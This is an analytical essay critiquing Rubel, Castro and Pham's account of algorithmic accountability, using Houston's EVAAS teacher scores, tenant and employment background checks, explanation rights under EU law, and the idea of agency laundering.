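Rubel, Castro and Pham conclude that the teachers could not reasonably endorse this system. They count the stakes against it because teachers could lose their jobs and reputations. On reliability, they cite the "house-of-cards" remark. On responsibility, they point out that teachers do not cause data-entry mistakes or glitches in the code. They add that the system probably burdened teachers in poor schools more heavily.

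Their point about stakes is well supported, but their claim about reliability needs more evidence than they give. The court distinguished between whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, using its own algorithms and the right data, and whether a correctly calculated score measures how well someone teaches. The "house-of-cards" remark concerned the first question. It shows that mistakes could spread and that teachers couldn't detect them, but the opinion includes no estimate of how many scores were wrong.

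A single mistake may also have little effect on other teachers' scores. Suppose a simplified model compares each of 1,000 teachers with their overall average, and correcting a mistake raises one teacher's result by 5 points. The average rises by 0.005 points, which lowers Ana's index by about 0.003. That would matter only to a teacher whose index was almost exactly on a boundary. EVAAS is more complicated, but the way its scores depend on one another is better evidence that teachers could not verify their scores than that most scores were inaccurate.

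A stronger argument available to Rubel and his coauthors is that the district would not promptly correct a score even after someone found a mistake in it. To defend this, the district would need a principle such as "an employer may rely on a mistake about you if correcting it is expensive". A teacher facing dismissal could hardly endorse that principle, however rare the mistakes were.

Rubel and his co-authors add little with their point about responsibility, because a clerical error already makes a score unreliable. Responsibility would be a separate problem if SAS calculated a score correctly and it still reflected poverty, illness or poor facilities. They make that argument about Washington, DC, and it would apply to Houston if EVAAS failed to allow for such influences.

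Whether it did is also the main question about relative burden. The authors' evidence on this comes from Ohio, where *The Plain Dealer* and StateImpact Ohio analyzed 2011–12 results. They found that two-thirds of low-poverty districts had positive value-added scores, while two-thirds of high-poverty districts had negative ones. Almost 40 percent of low-poverty schools scored above the state's target, compared with 20 percent of high-poverty schools. These scores are for schools and districts, so they aren't direct evidence about individual teachers in Houston.

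SAS's *Topics in Value-Added Modeling* argues that a model that uses students' earlier scores already captures poverty's earlier effects on them. It cites 2019 data from Michigan, where schools' growth in mathematics had little or no correlation with their share of disadvantaged students. SAS has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the figures are again for schools rather than teachers. Poverty can also affect how much students learn during the year, which earlier scores would capture only in part. The Texas version of the model does adjust for students' economic status, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Value Added Model (VAM) Guidance* (2025).

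Neither pattern establishes whether the model is biased. Teachers in poor schools might score lower because of bias, or because those schools have more trouble recruiting effective teachers. The authors acknowledge the same ambiguity in Tennessee, where mathematics teachers outscored English teachers, though they suspect bias. The claim about relative burden in Houston is plausible but unproven.

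### Why the law asks less

The legal and moral standards can differ widely, as they did in *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), the case of the two Tennessee teachers rated on school-wide scores in subjects they did not teach. Rubel, Castro and Pham think the state wronged both teachers, but the court upheld the system, also a SAS product, because it was not irrational. The court's examples of irrational measures included judging a Tennessee teacher by the test scores of students in Arizona or by whether the Nashville Sounds baseball team had a winning season.

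A measure passes a rational-basis test if a policymaker could sensibly think it would advance some legitimate goal. A measure that helps on the whole can therefore pass even if it makes serious mistakes about particular people. The Reasonable Endorsement Test is harder to pass because it requires considering those people individually. The procedural claim in Houston is closer to this test because it also starts from the position of a person who may lose her job through a mistake. But a district could meet the procedural requirement by disclosing everything needed to check a score and still fail the moral test if the score measured teaching poorly.

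Tennessee has since changed the practice that affected Wagner and Braeuner. State law now requires districts to offer at least one alternative way to measure growth in subjects such as art and physical education, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (2026). One option is a portfolio, which lets teachers of these subjects earn individual scores.

### Do the scores measure teaching?

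Rubel, Castro and Pham cite two cautions from the American Statistical Association when they criticise IMPACT, the Washington scheme. The first is that most studies find teachers account for between 1 and 14 percent of the variability in test scores. The second is that value-added estimates have large standard errors that make rankings unstable, even with several years of data.

The 1-to-14-percent range is less damaging to value-added models than it sounds, because a model averages over many students. Suppose teachers account for a share *p* of the variation among students, each class has *n* students, and all other influences are independent from one student to the next. Teachers then account for *np*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*p*) of the variation between class averages. With 25 students, that is 20 percent when *p* is 0.01 and 80 percent when *p* is 0.14. In practice, classmates share influences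 other than their teacher, which makes the estimates worse, but adjusting for earlier scores makes them better. The association's range is therefore compatible with both a nearly useless measure and a fairly good one. The warning about standard errors is more damaging, because it concerns the estimates themselves.

Some evidence also supports the scores. The court quotes Rothstein's concession that there is "pretty good evidence" that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effects on growth in test scores, which suggests they are not just noise. But even with a correlation across thousands of teachers, the scores could still be wrong about many individuals, and Rothstein was accepting a definition of effectiveness limited to standardised tests.

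The best-known evidence that high-stakes evaluation can help students comes from studies of IMPACT, the teacher evaluation system in Washington, D.C. IMPACT combined classroom observations with value-added scores for teachers of tested subjects, and the district dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring 2 percent of teachers in 2010 and 5 percent in 2011. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff (2015) compared teachers just above and just below the score under which they were threatened with dismissal. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points and improved the later ratings of those who stayed by 0.27 of a standard deviation. Melinda Adnot and colleagues (2017) found that when low-rated teachers left, student achievement rose by about 0.21 of a standard deviation in mathematics and 0.14 in reading.

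These gains are substantial, but they are evidence for the scheme as a whole, and most of the district's teachers had no individual value-added score because they did not teach tested subjects. Dee and Wyckoff also measured improvement by IMPACT's own ratings, so some of it could reflect teachers learning what earns a high rating. A scheme can also raise average achievement while misjudging individual teachers. Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher in Washington, did so well in her observations that her evaluators asked to film her as an example to others, but her value-added score pulled her overall rating down to average.

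Benefits to students still matter under the Reasonable Endorsement Test, because students also have a claim to fair terms. A teacher can't reasonably reject every system that might make a mistake if the alternative leaves children with teachers who can't teach. But she can reasonably reject a risk of mistakes that the district could easily have reduced.

### Better than the alternatives?

Rubel, Castro and Pham raise an objection to their own argument. Principals have biases and favourites and sometimes act arbitrarily, so even a flawed score may be better than leaving everything to them. It is also harder for teachers to influence a score through flattery.

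They reply that being better than an earlier system does not make a system justifiable, because there may be other options, including better algorithms and lower stakes. Their example is a health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It was probably better for both Black and White patients than no algorithm, but it helped White patients more because it used past spending as a sign of medical need. The researchers then built a version that worked about equally well for both groups.

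This is correct but incomplete. The authors can't ignore comparisons with the alternatives, because their own test depends on them. Whether someone can reasonably object to a burden depends partly on how much the alternatives would burden other people. If the only alternative to EVAAS had been a principal's whim, many teachers might reasonably have endorsed EVAAS. But Houston could have paid for corrections, or used a low score as a reason to observe a teacher more closely before deciding anything. The objection therefore supports using some value-added information more than it supports what Houston did.

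### EVAAS and Houston in 2025–26

Support for these measures had declined by the end of the 2010s. According to THE Journal's *State Rules on Teacher Evals Reverting to Pre-ESSA Status Quo* (2019), ten states and Washington, DC, had dropped their requirement that evaluations consider objective evidence of student learning, while Alabama and Texas had added one. But EVAAS is still widely used. Tennessee uses its version in evaluations, and the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Value-Added Resources* lists EVAAS as the state's value-added method. Pennsylvania's version, PVAAS, was supplying data for the 2025–26 school year.

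EVAAS has also returned to Texas in a different role. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas VAM*, SAS runs a statewide model with the agency and Texas Tech University, and the state uses it to check the data behind districts' nominations for extra teacher pay. Since 2025–26, districts have also been able to use the model for free as one of their own measures of student growth. The pay programme covered 809 school systems that year, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces $750 Million In Teacher Incentive Allotment Awards*. Teachers could more easily endorse this use of EVAAS, because missing a bonus is less serious than losing a job.

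SAS now publishes a technical description of the Texas model, *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024). It helps outsiders assess the method, but it would not have satisfied the Houston court, which wanted teachers to be able to check individual scores. Clerical problems also remain. The Texas Education Agency warns that the model takes its class lists from a single snapshot in February, and suggests that districts where many students move may prefer a measure that lets them verify the lists locally.

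Houston now uses the Teacher Excellence System. In 2025–26, classroom observation counts for 45 percent of a teacher's evaluation, student outcomes for 35 percent, planning and professionalism for 15 percent, and a school-wide plan for 5 percent, according to Houston ISD's *TES Guidebook* (2025). For most core subjects up to eighth grade, the district measures the share of a teacher's students who reach set levels of growth and achievement on a commercial test. Teachers can review their class lists and ask for corrections. The arithmetic is much simpler than EVAAS's.

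A teacher's result still depends on everyone else's, because the district awards outcome points by ranking teachers against others in the same group. It aims to place 40 percent of scores below "Proficient", so that share would stay the same even if every teacher improved equally. A teacher can calculate her own students' results but can't confirm her rank without her colleagues' data. From 2026–27, ratings will help set salaries that range from $70,000 to $101,000, according to Houston ISD's *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained*. Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan* reports that the state-appointed school board approved the evaluation system 8–0 and that its link to pay angered the district's largest teachers' union.

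## Information, agency and responsibility for automated decisions

Reliability, responsibility, stakes and relative burden mostly concern the jobs, money or liberty that people lose because of a system. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that a system could do well on all four factors and still wrong people by keeping them from understanding what happened to them. They introduce the problem with two background checks.

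### Two background checks

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for a job at the Red Cross, which turned her down. A report from the screening company ChoicePoint had listed a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine, but the charge belonged to a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. ChoicePoint had enough information to tell the two women apart, including the Arkansas woman's address and Social Security number, but its "instant" product didn't use it. The company said it could not change its sources, so its next instant report would repeat the mistake. Taylor then found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her, one of which added charges against a Chantel Taylor in Florida.

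Carmen Arroyo of Connecticut wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her landlord, WinnResidential, used CoreLogic's CrimSAFE product to screen him and rejected him in April 2016. The leasing staff gave her no reason and told her to get the report from the screening company, according to the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023). CoreLogic at first asked for a power of attorney, which Mikhail lacked the capacity to grant. It later agreed to accept proof that she was his conservator, but her copies didn't show the required court seal.

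The book blames CoreLogic for keeping the details from the apartment complex, and treats the rejection as the result of an error. The Second Circuit's later ruling in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) differs on both points. CrimSAFE shows landlords the full record by default, and WinnResidential had chosen to hide it from on-site staff. The record was a real shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, still pending when WinnResidential rejected Mikhail. Arroyo, his mother, learned of the charge from WinnResidential in December 2016 and got it dropped by the following April. Mikhail was allowed to move in that June.

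The Reasonable Endorsement Test already counts against both background checks. Taylor lost a job over another woman's record, and Arroyo's son lost a home over an unproven charge. But the test's four factors don't explain why it also mattered that both women lacked information. The facts of Arroyo's case illustrate this better than the book's account of them, because CoreLogic's data were accurate and she still spent months not knowing what she had to answer.

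### Practical and cognitive agency

Practical agency is the ability to act effectively on one's own values, and it requires information. Someone who wants to build a career needs to know how her organisation works, and a supervisor who withholds information she needs to do her job well makes it harder for her to pursue something she values.

Cognitive agency is the ability to form and revise one's beliefs, desires and attitudes by assessing reasons, even where one cannot change the outcome. Rubel and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who distinguishes deciding whether to do something from deciding whether to believe something. People choose their actions, but they control their attitudes by judging what is true or what matters, which Hieronymi calls evaluative control. For example, a person can't sensibly decide whether to resent a landlord without some idea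 of what the landlord did.

To show that this ability deserves respect, the authors cite Thomas Hill's argument that even a kind lie can be an affront, because it stops someone from understanding their own situation. They think withholding information can do the same. That doesn't follow in every case, since a person who stays silent has not misled anyone, and the authors accept that nobody has to give strangers healthy recipes, for example. Their argument is most convincing when whoever withholds the information also made the decision.

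If the Red Cross has filled the job and will not reconsider, learning about the mix-up can't help Taylor get it, but it lets her see that the Red Cross rejected her because of someone else's record, not anything she had done. The authors mention this possibility but rely more on Arroyo, who they say could no longer use the facts once she had lost the chance to move her son in. But she used them to get the charge dropped, so Taylor is the better example of someone who is owed an explanation that can't change the outcome.

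### What people can claim to know

Rubel and colleagues propose three principles, each with a stronger version. All three claims are defeasible, meaning that good enough reasons can override them.

| Principle | When a person has the claim | What strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed practical agency: a claim to information | The system restricts the person's practical agency and weighs heavily on a significant part of their life, and the information would help them correct or reduce its effects | The system supposedly reflects things the person is responsible for, and it makes errors |
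| Informational control: a claim to correct false data | The restriction and its effects are the same, and a correction would undo or reduce them | The system supposedly reflects things the person is responsible for |
| Informed cognitive agency: a claim to information | The system affects a significant part of the person's life | The system supposedly reflects things the person is responsible for |

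The cognitive principle applies more widely than the practical one but usually requires less detail. To challenge their scores, Houston's teachers needed enough technical information to find errors. To judge how the district had treated them, they needed to know in general how the scores worked, to be told frankly about the scores' flaws, and to know that the district wouldn't pay to correct mistakes. Practical information can also go to a lawyer or union, but cognitive agency requires the affected person to understand.

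The practical principle's condition that the information would help is awkward, because people often can't show this until they have the information. Until Arroyo knew what the charge was, she could not have known that she could get it dropped. The condition makes more sense if it requires that the information could reasonably be expected to help.

The Loomis case raises a different difficulty. The authors say that cognitive agency entitles Loomis to know how well COMPAS predicts reoffending, but also that the court respected his cognitive agency because the judge gave independent reasons for the sentence. Those reasons explain the sentence, but Loomis still can't tell from them how much to believe his high-risk score. The court required warnings in later reports, but these came too late to help him.

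Rubel and his coauthors accept several limits on people's claims to information about automated decisions. Music recommendations and map routes don't restrict anyone's practical agency, and they regard insurance premiums and airline prices as borderline. The cost of providing information counts against a claim, and so can a company's interest in privacy. They argue that a claim can hold even if many people will never use the information, just as doctors must inform patients even though most don't refuse treatment. Their principles don't settle exactly what a person should learn or when other interests outweigh the claim.

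Some information about a system matters even to people it barely affects. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google more often showed ads suggesting an arrest record when people searched for names associated with Black people. White people had little personal stake in this, but Rubel and his co-authors think they had a claim to know about it as citizens. They call this democratic agency, meaning access to the information people need to judge whether power over them is exercised legitimately.

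Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, develop the idea using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen. There was some evidence that it reduced burglary, but police also used its predictions to justify helicopter patrols and intensive questioning of people in the marked areas. The evidence on burglary made it harder for citizens to see how little evidence supported these other uses. Google is a private company rather than a government, and they leave open which private companies owe the public this kind of information.

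### Is there a right to an explanation?

European law has moved towards the authors' view of what a good explanation contains. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer must be able to understand which of their data the assessment used, and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court said that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but that it could be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result.

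Rubel and colleagues also favour such counterfactual explanations, because they are easy to understand and needn't reveal a company's methods. Telling Arroyo that her son would have been accepted without the criminal charge would have served her practical agency well. It would have served her cognitive agency less well, because it leaves out that the check took no account of her son's condition, which Rubel and colleagues consider one of the morally important facts.

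Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people usually have no such right. They say an explanation is often unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or worse than other ways of securing what people want from it. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in public policy.

Karlan and Kugelberg's first argument is strongest against the practical principle. If regular audits would catch Taylor's mix-up sooner than she could, she may need an audit more than an explanation. The argument works less well against the cognitive principle, because an audit wouldn't by itself help her understand the decision. Karlan and Kugelberg could still deny that understanding is important enough to support a right, though the authors claim something weaker than an absolute right. In reply to the second objection, the authors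 agree that their principles aren't special to algorithms. They think automated systems need particular attention because people are worse at guessing how a machine goes wrong than how an official does.

### Agency laundering

An explanation is of limited use if it directs attention away from whoever made the decision. Rubel and colleagues call one way of doing this agency laundering: evading moral responsibility for an outcome by attributing its cause to another person, group, process or technology. Their first example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject without angering the colleagues who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of people who are certain to abolish it, and then tells the protesters that the committee decided. This meets five conditions:

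1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of decisions. The chair is in charge of the curriculum.
2. The agent gives someone or something else a causal role in that area. The committee votes to abolish the subject.
3. The agent presents this contributor as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. The chair implies that the committee will weigh the evidence fairly.
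4. The agent thereby obscures its own causal role. The chair's colleagues don't see that the chair arranged the result.
5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for what happened. The chair explains why there was a committee, but not why the subject had to go.

The fifth condition is the important one because Rubel and his co-authors think that being responsible for something means that others can properly ask for your reasons. The chair's colleagues don't know what to ask, and that is wrong even if the subject deserved to go.

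It also separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Suppose another chair knows that any committee would abolish the subject, but appoints one out of a belief that departments should govern themselves. The result is the same, and the chair's influence may be just as hard to see. But this chair only has to account for appointing the committee, and can do so honestly.

Uber's app encouraged drivers to work when it predicted surge pricing, the higher fares it charged when passengers outnumbered drivers. If enough drivers responded, the surge disappeared and they earned ordinary fares. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, said of surge pricing, "The market is setting the price." Rubel and his co-authors call this laundering, because Uber designed the pricing system and its prompts helped to end the surges it predicted. They don't object in the same way to messages telling drivers they are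 close to an earnings goal. Those also push people to work longer, but Uber openly describes them as incentives.

The same reasoning applies to the "responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias's idea that nobody may be responsible for harm caused by a machine that learns unpredictably. Rubel and his coauthors don't decide whether such gaps exist. But if a company sells a robot toy without fully testing it and the toy injures a child, the company can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could predict what the toy would do, because it still has to explain why it sold the toy.

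### Did Houston launder its decisions?

Houston's school district was responsible for employing teachers, gave EVAAS a role in deciding who left, and vouched for the scores as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel and colleagues argue that by stressing the scores' reliability, the district obscured its own choice to remove teachers over results for which they weren't responsible. In their view, it then gave those teachers a faulty account by calling them ineffective when the scores did not establish that.

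The last two steps are open to question. The district had an official policy of using the scores, so in that respect it resembled the second chair more than the first. It also played the scores down in court, whereas one would expect a launderer to blame them. The charge is more convincing when it concerns an individual teacher who asked why she had scored badly. The district couldn't tell her but still treated the score as a reason to end her contract, which made the district harder to question.

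Arroyo's landlord, WinnResidential, may be a clearer case of laundering. The authors suggest that laundering could occur in background checks but don't work out an example. According to the Second Circuit, WinnResidential chose which kinds of record would count against applicants. When Arroyo complained to a state commission, WinnResidential answered that it didn't know the facts behind the findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports, though its own managers could see the records. It did have a respectable reason for hiding records from leasing staff, whose commissions might have swayed them, and it wrote in its rejection letter, which the Arroyos never received, that CoreLogic hadn't made the decision. The court held that CoreLogic did not legally cause the rejection, because the landlord had controlled the settings and the decision.

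Rubel and his coauthors argue that Loomis's case, by contrast, was not agency laundering, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court required judges to give their own reasons, independent of the score. They leave open whether someone can launder their agency unintentionally.

### A secret but accurate score

At the end of the book, Rubel and colleagues leave open whether access to information is itself a condition of reasonable endorsement. In the fourth chapter, they present claims to information as distinct from the four factors, and say Taylor would have such a claim even if the reporting system were otherwise acceptable. But they also say she could not reasonably endorse a system that denied her even the most basic information about how it worked.

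Suppose a school district dismisses Dana, a teacher, because of a score that is accurate, reflects only her own teaching and burdens no group unfairly. The district refuses to say how the score works. If reasonable endorsement does not require that information, the score passes the test and the dismissal may be permissible. The district still owes Dana an explanation, but it could provide one afterwards without giving her job back.

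If information is a condition, the district may wrong Dana by dismissing her at all, even though she teaches badly and an open system would have reached the same result. The district would have to explain the score or stop using it for dismissals. The condition would not rule out every secret score, because the need for information could vary with the stakes, as the need for accuracy does.

The second answer fits the test better. People endorse principles, and the district's principle is that it may dismiss teachers who score badly on an accurate measure and also refuse to explain the measure. Teachers can accept the first part and reject the second, especially since a general explanation would be little burden on the district. They also can't know that the score is accurate except by trusting the district.

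The district would have a better argument for secrecy if explaining the score would let teachers manipulate it. Teachers might then accept some secrecy, provided that someone independent checked the results. Similarly, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires companies that claim trade secrets to show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. Rubel and colleagues also suggest that human overseers could check decisions on behalf of people who can't see the reasons. That would protect Dana against a mistaken score, but she still wouldn't know what was wrong with her teaching.
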